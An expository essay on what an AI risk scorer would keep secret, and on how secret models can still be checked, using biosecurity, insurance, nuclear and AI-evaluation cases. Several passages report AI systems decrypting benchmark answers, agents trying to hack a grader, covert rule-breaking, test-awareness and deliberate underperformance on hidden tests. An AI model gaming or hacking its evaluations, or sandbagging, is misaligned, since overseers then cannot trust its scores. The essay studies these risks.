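A dispute over two papers in 2011 and 2012 tested whether researchers could publish a dangerous result while withholding the method. The papers concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people.

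In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Scientists and health officials who needed the details would get them separately. This plan would have removed the data hazard but not the idea hazard, because journalists had already reported that the experiments had worked.

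Nobody found a practical way to share the missing details. Someone would have had to decide which scientists could see them, and stop those scientists from passing them on. Export controls and freedom of information laws made this harder. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The board met again in March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. Most members now thought that the papers would not immediately help anyone cause harm, and that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain. Fouchier had also clarified that his virus killed fewer of the ferrets that caught it through the air than news reports had suggested. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had biased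 the meeting toward this result. Both papers appeared in full within months.

The board changed its mind partly because it got better information about the papers and partly because the alternative was unworkable. The second reason applies less to an official AI scorer. Two journals and two university laboratories had no system for sharing secrets with strangers, but a government body could use existing secrecy laws and vetted staff. It would still have trouble sharing details with foreign governments and private defenders. The first reason applies fully, since people can misjudge a hazard when they have only a summary and alarming headlines.

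### What AI testers withhold

AI developers and government testers now often publish results without the sensitive details, as the board first recommended. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which volunteers drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who had only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had the AI system Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic published the scores but not the plans or the full marking scheme. Readers could calculate the 2.5-fold increase, but they couldn't judge whether a plan with a high mark would have worked.

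Anthropic publishes no results from the nuclear-risk tests of its models. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, runs the tests. To protect secret nuclear information, it gives Anthropic only summary measures and guidance, so the company doesn't learn exactly what its system got right.

Testers have reasons besides misuse for keeping questions private. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio and its partners announced in April 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22 percent, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44 percent. The researchers published these results but not all the questions, because some could be misused and because an AI system trained on the questions would get a misleadingly high score. Britain's AI Security Institute has likewise said that it keeps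 the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, a concern that would apply even if every question were harmless.

In cybersecurity, testers can be more open because many hazards are temporary. A software flaw is most dangerous before the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix. In July 2025, Google's security researchers began announcing within a week that they had found a flaw in a named product, while withholding the technical details. The policy also covered flaws found by Google's AI system Big Sleep. The product's maker gets 90 days to fix the flaw, and the details normally come out later. Weaknesses in the human body aren't fixed on such a schedule, so a biological detail may still be dangerous decades after publication.

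California law now recognises some of these reasons. Since January 2026, it has required large AI developers to publish safety documents but let them remove passages to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets. A developer has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. But "public safety" covers both a dangerous laboratory technique and the estimate for step C, and people will disagree much more about removing the estimate.

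### The case for publishing more

Much of what a risk model contains is already public. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had put a list of dangerous biological agents on its website before the committee reviewed the DHS model. SaferAI took the attack steps in its models from a public catalogue, so withholding their names would protect nobody. But Bostrom argues that a ranking can draw attention to the worst items on a public list. This is a good reason to withhold the ranking, but not the list or the formula used to rank the items.

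Secrecy can draw attention too. Bostrom notes that an enemy who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. If a scorer published nine step estimates and blacked out the tenth, the redaction would reveal which step is the obstacle. A scorer could avoid this by deciding, before it knows the results, which kinds of numbers to withhold. The same rule would stop it from publishing only reassuring findings, which would leave the public too optimistic.

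Defenders also lose when testers and developers withhold details. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its AI system to attack about 30 organisations. Security specialists complained that the report lacked the technical traces they needed to look for the same intruders in their own networks. Those traces would have helped thousands of defenders and told the attackers little they didn't already know. In biology, a National Research Council report described in the Center for Effective Government's *Openness* (2006) concluded that the free exchange of research is an important part of protecting the United States from a biological attack.

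The DHS assessment supports the suspicion that secrecy can hide weak work, even unintentionally. DHS classified the whole report as secret and later declassified portions for the review. The classification hid the faulty formula for repeated attacks, which was useless to an attacker, along with material that could have helped one. A scorer should have to explain what an attacker would gain from each item it withholds. DHS could easily have done this for its ranking, but not for the formula.

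The undisclosed total is a harder case. It would have shown how many deaths the government expected from biological attacks, which might influence a terrorist choosing between biology and explosives, but would also have helped Congress decide how much to spend on preventing such attacks. A rounded figure would probably have given Congress most of what it needed while being of very little use to a terrorist.

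### Hazards differ by scenario

A scorer that used one secrecy rule for every kind of harm would hide too much about accidents or too little about pathogens.

| Scenario | Who could misuse the detailed estimates | How long the hazard lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses AI to help develop a biological weapon | Terrorists and hostile states | Possibly decades |
| Criminals use AI to break into a company's network | Other criminals | Often until the company fixes the weakness |
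| An amateur uses AI to fake invoices | Other fraudsters, who mostly know the method | Hard to tell, but the harm is limited |
| AI trading programs cause a market crash by accident | A speculator who could set off the same crash | Until the exchange changes its rules |
| An AI system makes a mistake while running a factory | Saboteurs, if they can cause the same mistake | Until the factory changes its controls |

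In the last two scenarios nobody is trying to cause harm, so publishing the estimates mostly helps people who want to prevent it. If the model shows that the factory's alarm is the weakest safeguard, other factories can check their own alarms. The scorer might still withhold the exact input that confuses the AI system until its developer has fixed the problem.

The reactor studies that DHS used as its model dealt with accidents, and the US nuclear regulator published them. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) quotes a 1976 warning from Norman Rasmussen, who led the best known of these studies, that their assumption of random failure was "surely not valid" for deliberate acts. An AI risk scorer could closely follow the reactor studies' method and openness when it models accidents, but for deliberate attacks it would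 need a different method and would have to keep more of the results secret.

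## What would have to be kept secret for AI developers, and from them?

An AI risk scorer would also hold secrets that are of little use to an attacker. Much of the best evidence about an AI system is on its developer's computers, and developers have commercial reasons to keep it there. The scorer would also have to hide some of its work from developers, especially the questions it uses to test their systems.

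### What a scorer would need to see

To put numbers on the ransomware example, a scorer would want five kinds of data that developers usually keep to themselves.

| Data | What the scorer would do with it | Main reason for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Test results for unreleased systems | Estimate how much the next system will help criminals | Rivals would learn how far ahead the developer is |
| Training details, such as methods and computing power | Forecast how fast systems will improve | Rivals could copy the methods |
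| Safeguard performance | Estimate how often criminals get help despite the system's refusals | Criminals would learn which tricks work |
| Incident reports | Compare the estimates with real events | Attackers could exploit weaknesses that nobody has fixed |
| Usage records | Count the people who ask for help with ransomware | Users expect their conversations to stay private |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two of these reasons. Some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information".

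If a developer is publicly traded, a test result for an unreleased system could also move its share price, and scorer staff who saw the result early could profit. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. A scorer that saw every developer's data would need a broader ban, because one company's good result can lower another's share price.

Outsiders have already seen much of this material. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI systems, spent part of 2026 studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what the company provided, which included measures of training progress, the computing power used for each kind of training, test scores for internal systems, forecasts for a future system, and interviews with staff.

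Developers can also refuse to cooperate. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest system to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). A scorer without legal powers would need developers' consent, and those with the worst results would have the most reason to withhold it.

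Developers can reasonably ask whether a scorer would keep their data safe. METR (2026) disclosed two near-misses. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to some publicly available AI systems and used up a lot of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its servers and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. A scorer with files from every leading developer would be a more attractive target than METR.

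### Recovering a developer's secret from the score

Suppose the 3 percent success rate in the ransomware example comes from trials that the developer ran privately and showed to the scorer in confidence. The scorer publishes its model, in which 50 groups make two attempts each and every success does $100 million of harm. It also publishes the result, $300 million a year. A reader can work backwards, as with the drug rebate:

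50 × 2 × p × $100 million = $300 million, so p = 3 percent

A more detailed model can reveal more. Suppose the developer has announced that criminals would succeed 5 percent of the time if the system had no safeguards. The scorer assumes that criminals who get round the safeguards succeed at that rate, and that the rest succeed 1 percent of the time, as they would without AI. If b is the share who get round the safeguards, then in percentage points

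1 + 4b = 3

so b is one half. The developer never published that number, and criminals would find it encouraging.

Statisticians protect taxpayers' privacy by publishing averages over thousands or millions of people. That doesn't work for the leading AI developers, because there are too few of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number at roughly five. Suppose the scorer publishes only the average success rate across five developers' systems, which is 3 percent. One developer then replaces its system with a new one, and the average rises to 3.4 percent. The sum of the five rates has gone from 15 to 17, so the new system's rate is 2 percentage points higher than the old one's. Companies announce their releases, so readers can tell whose system it is.

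Each developer can also subtract its own figure from a published average. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). If METR had published an average for the four, each company could have worked out the average for its three rivals. Statistical offices commonly withhold a figure that covers fewer than three firms, or one that a single firm dominates. Under that rule, many averages for AI developers would be withheld, especially for a risk that only one or two systems affect.

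Rounding doesn't help much either. In this model the harm is $10 billion times the success rate, so an estimate of $300 million, rounded to the nearest $100 million, still puts the rate between 2.5 and 3.5 percent. A band of $100 million to $1 billion would hide the rate better, because the rate could be anywhere from 1 to 10 percent. But criminals succeed 1 percent of the time without AI, so readers could no longer tell whether the system made any difference. Congress can still use a rough cost for a drug programme that hides the rebate, but the harm estimate here depends almost entirely on the success rate, so hiding the rate also hides the finding.

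The scorer can avoid this problem by running its own trials, because it then has no developer's figure to protect. Once a system is on sale, rivals can also pay for access and run trials, so the 3 percent is worth protecting mainly before release. Training methods are still worth protecting after release, because outsiders can't measure them directly.

### What the law lets developers withhold

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, treats released systems differently from those used only internally. When a large developer releases a system, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Only staff with a specific need may read the internal-use summaries, and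 the public can't get them through a records request.

The developer itself decides whether a redaction in a published document is "necessary" to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and the redaction clause doesn't require it to show anyone the unredacted text it keeps.

Developers can keep much of their information private without meeting even that test. The law requires summaries, and a number left out of a summary is not a redaction, so the developer doesn't have to explain it. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had no specific redactions to comment on in Anthropic's February 2026 report, but that report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that the public couldn't see. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out. SB 53 protects against selective summaries mainly by banning materially false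 or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

A federal scorer might get some of California's incident reports. State officials may share them with the federal government, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the state law's first year, says California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

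New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The act allows redactions on nearly the same grounds as California's law and similarly requires developers to describe and justify each redaction where possible, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits from the final version but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

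European officials see more. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a risk report on each system covered by the code's safety chapter. They may redact the risk report only where national security laws require it. The public gets at most a summary, without anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI that break the Act's own rules.

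The three sets of rules have similar grounds for keeping information from the public, but who holds the full report matters more to a scorer. A scorer inside the AI Office could work from the full report, whereas one in Sacramento would have to ask the developer for it.

### The US bills and Amodei's plan

Congress has passed no comparable law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

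The proposals differ in who would see developers' secrets. As introduced in September 2025, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Department of Energy demand a system's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a framework under which CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate systems before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, developers could release their systems anyway, so they might gain by handing over their data slowly.

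Anthropic had been circulating a bill that leaked in October 2026, and it promised to revise the bill after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous system harder to stop (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Massachusetts senate has passed a bill that requires independent evaluators to test the most capable systems. The house version has no such requirement, and the two chambers have until January 5 to agree (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

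Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed the widest access for outsiders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for every leading developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The evaluators would report incidents and check that the company kept its safety commitments. The precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for federal legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, and two kinds of limit on the pace of development.

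The plan is clearer about what evaluators could see than about what they could publish. Anthropic's earlier legislative framework would require developers to issue a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A rating and assignment system would stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the evaluator should publish a review. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. METR's team at Anthropic can publish its conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but that does not necessarily mean it can publish the evidence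 for them.

### What developers should not see

A scorer that publishes its test questions can expect AI systems to learn the answers, even if no developer intends it. Developers train their systems on huge amounts of internet text, which may include the test and its solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, partly because leading systems could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory.

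Encrypting a test's answers may not keep them from the AI being tested. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a public test, then found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them. Amodei describes a more serious incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers without being asked to and tried to hack the "grader" that marked their work. A scorer would therefore have to protect its questions and marking from the systems it tests as well as from the companies that build them.

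Developers can also exploit a test without seeing the questions, if they can submit models often enough. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study of a website where users vote on chatbots' answers, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before it released Llama 4. A company that does this can publish its best result and withhold the rest.

A low score on a test of dangerous skills is best for the developer. Suppose the scorer sets 100 secret hacking problems. It estimates the criminals' success rate at 3 percent if a system solves 60 of them and 1.5 percent if it solves 20. A developer that obtained the problems could train a system that can solve 60 to fail 40 of those. The published estimate of harm would fall from $300 million to $150 million, though the system would help criminals as much as before. If the solutions leaked by accident, a system that had memorised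 them might solve 90 problems, and the scorer would overestimate the danger. Someone who knew only that the test had leaked couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low.

SaferAI's cyberattack models depend on two public sets of tests, so both errors can affect them. The problem is worse for tests of whether a system behaves well. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught AI systems to game the tests that companies report. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, announced that special training had cut covert rule-breaking by the AI system o3 from 13 to 0.4 percent in their tests. But o3 also wrote more often that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness improved its behaviour. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help if a system can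 recognise a test by its style.

Even a secret test may be usable only once, because the developer can record the questions if the scorer sends them to a system on the developer's servers. The scorer could run the system on its own computers instead, but the developer would have to hand over the weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. Otherwise the scorer has to trust the developer's promise not to keep records, or pay experts to write new questions for every system.

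Thresholds need less protection than test questions. If a law delayed the release of any system with an expected harm above $250 million, developers would have to know that figure to obey it. SB 53 already requires them to publish how they define their own danger thresholds. The scorer could also reveal how it converts solved problems into a success rate. If a developer responds by making its system worse at hacking in general, the real risk falls along with the score. The developer can lower the score without lowering the risk only if it can tell the test from real use, so the scorer should hide the questions.

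### Who should decide what is secret?

Developers already publish some of the data they might be expected to guard most closely. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave test results for an unreleased system. The system scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Rivals could use these scores to estimate how far ahead Anthropic was. The company evidently thought publication was worth giving rivals this information, so a developer that wants to withhold a similar result should have to explain what makes it different.

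The amount that developers withhold also depends on the subject. METR's pilot study with four companies looked at whether AI agents inside a company could escape its control. METR found that, except where its report said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR's later study of Anthropic's research speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that progress on well-specified tasks was running at about twice its earlier rate, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say whether its findings depended on redacted material, but it sometimes struggled to describe what was missing without revealing it.

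Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This argument is stronger in AI than it would be in most industries, because if the missing pages show how to speed up AI research, publishing them could speed up every developer, which is the danger METR was studying. But the argument also suits a company that wants to stay ahead of its rivals, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material it covers.

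A summary can mislead without stating anything false. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's commentary *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below a doubling and called it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. The difference bears on how close the company was to its own limits. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July systems was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

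In November a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. On December 4 White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused, citing the same commercial reasons, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by December 11. Rivals can't copy methods from a document they never see, so the company's commercial reasons for not publishing the evidence are weak reasons for not showing it to the committee in confidence. Anthropic could still fairly object that the committee might leak the report, but the two sides could negotiate over the committee's security.

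Cotra has a more general reason to distrust private evidence. An auditor can check a company's accounts in confidence because accountants agree on the rules. Research on the risk of losing control of AI is too new to have agreed rules, and companies rarely make claims about that risk that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. Other researchers need to see the evidence so they can debate what it means. Commercial secrecy therefore harms AI risk estimates more now than it would once the methods had settled.

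Developers will tend to withhold too much if they decide what is secret, while a scorer that decided alone might publish too much because it wouldn't bear the commercial loss. US agencies already have a procedure for similar conflicts. When someone requests a document that a company has marked as confidential, the agency generally notifies the company and considers its objections, but makes the decision itself. The company can then go to court to stop the release. A scorer could use the same procedure and ask the developer for a reason and an expiry date for each item it wants kept secret. Training details that would help a rival today may be of very little use in two years, and under SB 53 the developer would still have the full text.

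## How can a model with secret parts still be checked?

Even a scorer that gave reasons for every redaction would have to keep some things secret, such as the estimate that shows attackers which step is the obstacle. The public can't check those parts, but someone else can check them on its behalf. Regulators of insurance and nuclear power have done this for decades.

### Florida's reviews behind closed doors

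Insurers in Florida price hurricane cover with catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible storms and add up the damage to insured homes. Private companies sell most of these models and keep their workings secret. In 1995 the legislature created a commission to decide which models insurers may use to justify their prices. The law on the commission, *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* (Florida Statutes, 2025), gives it 12 members, including officials, actuaries and university experts. Insurers may not adjust a model that the commission has accepted.

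The modelling companies refused to discuss trade secrets at public meetings, where competitors could listen. But they were willing to reveal everything in confidence, according to the commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025). In 2005 the legislature exempted the secrets from the state's open-records and open-meetings laws.

A company first files a public document explaining how its model meets each of the commission's standards. A team of experts hired by the state then sends questions and spends several days at the company's offices. The team covers meteorology, statistics, structural engineering, actuarial science and computer science, and it can inspect code, data and trade secrets. The experts also watch the model run, because a company could otherwise recalibrate it to produce convenient results.

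Before they leave, the experts must confirm that they have deleted any secret material from their computers. The company can strike trade secrets from the team's report. If the team doubts that a passage is secret, the passage goes to the commission in a sealed envelope.

The commission discusses the secrets in a closed meeting. Under the rules in *Commission Structure* (2025), nobody may keep a phone or laptop within reach unless the meeting needs it, and members give their notes to the company before anyone leaves. The law requires a recording, which stays confidential. Members then return to a public meeting, where the company explains again how its model meets the standards. They vote there by roll call. A model that fails one standard fails the whole review, though the company can appeal.

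The commission asks a company for public documents only if it requires them from all companies, since singling one out would help its rivals. AI developers would probably want a scorer to promise the same.

### What the Florida experts missed

In March 2023, five experts spent four days reviewing a model from Verisk, a data company, and more than 40 people from the company took part. Three months later, Verisk told the commission that the version the experts had reviewed differed from the one it was now running. According to the commission's *Professional Team Report* (2023), the problem was in the software that turns damage into insured losses. The reviewed version did not fully match the research Verisk had presented to the experts. Verisk corrected it, and nine of the forms in its submission showed changed losses. Some of the experts returned for two days in November.

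Verisk found the mistake through its own routine tests before release. Experts on a short visit are good at judging whether a method makes sense, but much less likely to notice that a large program doesn't carry it out correctly. They can't examine every line, so the commission relies on companies to report what they find later. A company must report "without delay" if its customers are using anything different from the accepted model. If the difference changes expected losses by more than 1 percent in any postal area, the commission puts the difference in its most serious category.

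The reviews are also slow. In the current round, companies had to submit their models by early November 2026. The experts will visit between January and April 2027, and the commission expects to vote between May and July. AI developers can release several systems in that time.

But Florida doesn't review every estimate. Insurers can use a model accepted in this round for more than two years, running it on their own policies without asking the commission again. An AI risk scorer could likewise have its method reviewed every two years and apply it to each new system. The judgements about a new system, such as how much it helps criminals spread through a network, would still need a faster check. A small standing team of experts could do that if its members already knew the scorer's model.

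The public has to trust the experts and the commission, and the commission can become weak even if its rules don't change. In November 2025, five of its 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in statistics, meteorology and computer systems. It needs seven members present to do business, so one absence would have stopped it. The state's chief financial officer appoints the members for all five vacant seats, and their terms end when the officer's does.

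Acceptance also gives only limited assurance that a model is right, because the commission defines an "accurate" model as one that meets its standards and says it need not match known facts exactly. An insurer can get different answers from two accepted models.

### The public model beside the private ones

In 2001, Florida's legislature also began funding a model whose workings people can read, built by a team led by Florida International University. The university's *Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model* describes the model as a check on the "black boxes" of the insurance industry. The state insurance regulator uses it as a baseline when insurers ask to raise their prices.

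The model provides the scientific basis for insurance discounts on houses strengthened against storms, and these discounts can be large. According to the model's own website, the median yearly premium in 2023 for a $300,000 masonry house built in Miami in 1990 was about $21,000, or $10,000 if the owner had strengthened it.

The modellers publish their assumptions, equations and algorithms but keep the source code private "to ensure its integrity". An outsider could therefore build a copy from the published material, but would not find a programming mistake in the original code by reading it.

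Insurance Journal (2006) reported that the public model put insured losses from Hurricane Wilma at $7 billion, close to the actual $6.9 billion, while private models' estimates ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. One accurate estimate could be luck, but the modellers have since compared their results with insurers' claims from several hurricanes and report a correlation of 0.965 between estimated and actual losses. That shows the model can tell large losses from small ones, but a model that doubled every loss would also have a correlation of 1. Better evidence of accuracy is that actual losses were above the estimates in 51 percent of cases and below them in the rest.

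The website gives the number of comparisons as 66, but its main statistical test has 75 degrees of freedom, which for that test means 76 comparisons. The discrepancy may be a typing error or an out-of-date number. Outsiders can find it and ask about it because the modellers published the details.

In 2025 the public model produced the third-highest estimate of statewide losses among six models. The modellers present this as evidence in its favour, but it shows only that the model is not an outlier, because all six could share a mistake about how often hurricanes will strike.

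Florida Statutes require the public model to pass the same review as the private ones. The commission's experts (2025) found gaps in the public model's latest submission too, including assumptions the university had not explained. The model later passed. Publishing a model lets outsiders check it, but the state still pays experts to make sure it is checked.

### The nuclear regulator's own models

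The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks secret models by keeping its own. Companies that run nuclear plants model how equipment failures and human errors could combine to damage a reactor's core. The NRC has separate models for the same plants, called Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models. According to the NRC's *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*, they grew out of simple diagrams that NRC analysts used in the early 1980s to study near-accidents.

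NRC staff use the models to judge how serious a problem is. If inspectors find a faulty pump, analysts calculate how much it raised the yearly chance of core damage. An increase below 1 in 1,000,000 counts as minor, and an increase above 1 in 10,000 puts the finding in the most serious category. The company can run the same problem through its own model and dispute the result.

Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, each with a 1 percent chance of failing when needed. The company's analysts assume that the failures are independent, so they estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that both pumps fail. The NRC's analysts think that 5 percent of failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a bad batch of oil, so they estimate about 6 in 10,000. The two sides can trace the difference to this one assumption by comparing the combinations of failures in their models.

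A reviewer who read only the company's model might have accepted the assumption of independence without noticing it. Building a second model is a good way to expose unwritten assumptions, because the people building it have to make every choice themselves. But it misses errors that both models share. The NRC has to learn from the company how the plant works, and both models use much of the same industry data on how often pumps fail.

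Keeping the second model up to date also takes continual work. The NRC's *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* says the models should represent each plant as built and operated, and sets out a process for tracking errors and changes.

The NRC largely withholds the models from the public for security reasons, but it publishes many of the results. After a windstorm cut off outside power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa in August 2020, the NRC published an analysis that put the chance of core damage in such an event at about 8 in 10,000. Readers could see the number and the reasoning, but couldn't run the model. They have to trust the NRC. The companies have the knowledge and the motive to object if it overstates the risk, but nobody with the same access has a motive to object if it understates it.

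An AI risk scorer could copy this arrangement only if developers had models to compare with its own, and most developers don't estimate the probability of harm. A government could instead pay two separate teams to model the same scenario in secret, then publish how far apart their estimates were. In the ransomware example, readers would learn more about the uncertainty from seeing two estimates, such as $300 million and $450 million, than from seeing either one alone. The first comparison might take a year or more because both teams would have to build their models, but later ones would be quicker.

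### Certified redaction

Sometimes most of a document is public and the dispute is about the missing passages. An independent reader can then compare the full and published versions and tell the public whether the omissions matter.

Some critics of the budget scorekeepers want Congress to appoint a permanent ombudsman for CBO and JCT, who would make sure that both offices released the code and data behind their estimates and would certify that they withheld only what the law protects. Where data had to stay secret, the ombudsman would check that the offices published descriptions of the variables and summary statistics. The ombudsman would also report regularly to Congress on what was holding up further releases. Advocates of this plan prefer it to the single outside audit that House Budget Committee chairman Jodey Arrington has requested, because the models would keep changing after the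 audit ended.

The proposal would probably have the most effect at JCT. If JCT's undisclosed elasticities came from academic studies, releasing them would put no tax return at risk, so the ombudsman could not honestly certify that JCT had withheld only protected data. An ombudsman with a few staff could make that certification for many estimates, but could certify that the estimate itself is right for very few.

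For AI, the law is a poor guide to what should stay secret, since no statute lists the step estimates that would help a criminal. A reviewer of the ransomware model would have to answer three separate questions:

- Would the missing passages really help an attacker or a rival?
- Do the hidden numbers produce the published $300 million?
- Does anything in the missing passages weaken the published conclusion?

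METR answered the third question in its pilot study with four developers by saying that the redactions mattered to its conclusions only where it noted this in the report. A reader who trusts METR can therefore rely on the published version almost as if it were complete.

Certification helps less when the redactions are serious, as in METR's later study of Anthropic's research speed. METR told readers that the public version was a weak basis for judging the conclusion. That warning was useful, but readers still couldn't judge the conclusion.

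Certification can also leave out material that was never in the document, such as the internal tests behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. A reviewer should therefore be able to ask for the evidence behind a report as well as its full text.

Certification is fairly quick because the reviewer reads an existing report instead of building anything. The public has to trust that the reviewer is independent, which is easier if the developer can't choose the reviewer or veto the verdict.

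### Replication in place

Outsiders can also run a secret model without taking a copy. The US Census Bureau has a similar arrangement for confidential records, which approved researchers can analyse in secure rooms at universities and other institutions. They can't remove the files, and the bureau's staff check every result before it leaves.

In a pilot that the founders of the French certification agency cascad described in 2019, a reviewer entered the country's secure data centre online, reran a paper's code on the confidential data, and certified that it produced the published results. Readers never saw the data and had to trust only that the reviewer had run the code honestly.

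CBO could offer this for its closed models. A reviewer in a secure room could confirm that a health insurance model produced the published score, and change an assumption to see how the score moved. This would catch copying errors, undisclosed adjustments and mismatches between the program and its documentation. It would not show whether a 60 percent take-up rate was reasonable. Running the model may take hours, but getting permission can take months, as CBO's analysts have found with Census data.

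AI adds a complication because both sides may have secrets. The scorer wants to hide its test questions from the developer, and the developer wants to hide the system's weights from the scorer. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, offers a way round this. It works in four steps:

1. The scorer and the developer agree on a program that will run the test.
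2. The chip measures the program and signs a statement of exactly what it has loaded, so both sides can check that nobody has swapped it.
3. Each side sends its secret in encrypted form, and only the enclave can decrypt it.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the result, such as "60 of 100 problems solved".

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. They used GPT-2, a small public AI model from 2019, and a public set of biology questions in place of real secrets. The trial showed that the procedure could work, but not that a developer would trust it with its best model. Researchers at the University of Cambridge have since run standard safety tests on a larger public model, Llama 3.1, in an enclave.

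With an enclave, each side has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the other side. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secrets from protected machines and forge the signed statements. A developer that tests its system on its own servers has that physical access. The two sides could instead put the machine in a building that neither controls, with guards and cameras.

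The results also need checking before they leave the enclave. If the scorer's staff could run any program there, someone could use one to print the weights a little at a time. Both sides therefore have to approve the program in advance, which limits how freely the scorer can follow up a surprising result.

### Publishing the structure and hiding the values

A scorer can publish all of its formulas and code with invented inputs in place of the secret ones. The ransomware model then becomes a public program that multiplies the number of groups, the attempts by each group, the three success rates and the damage. Anyone can run it, but its output is meaningless until someone enters the real values.

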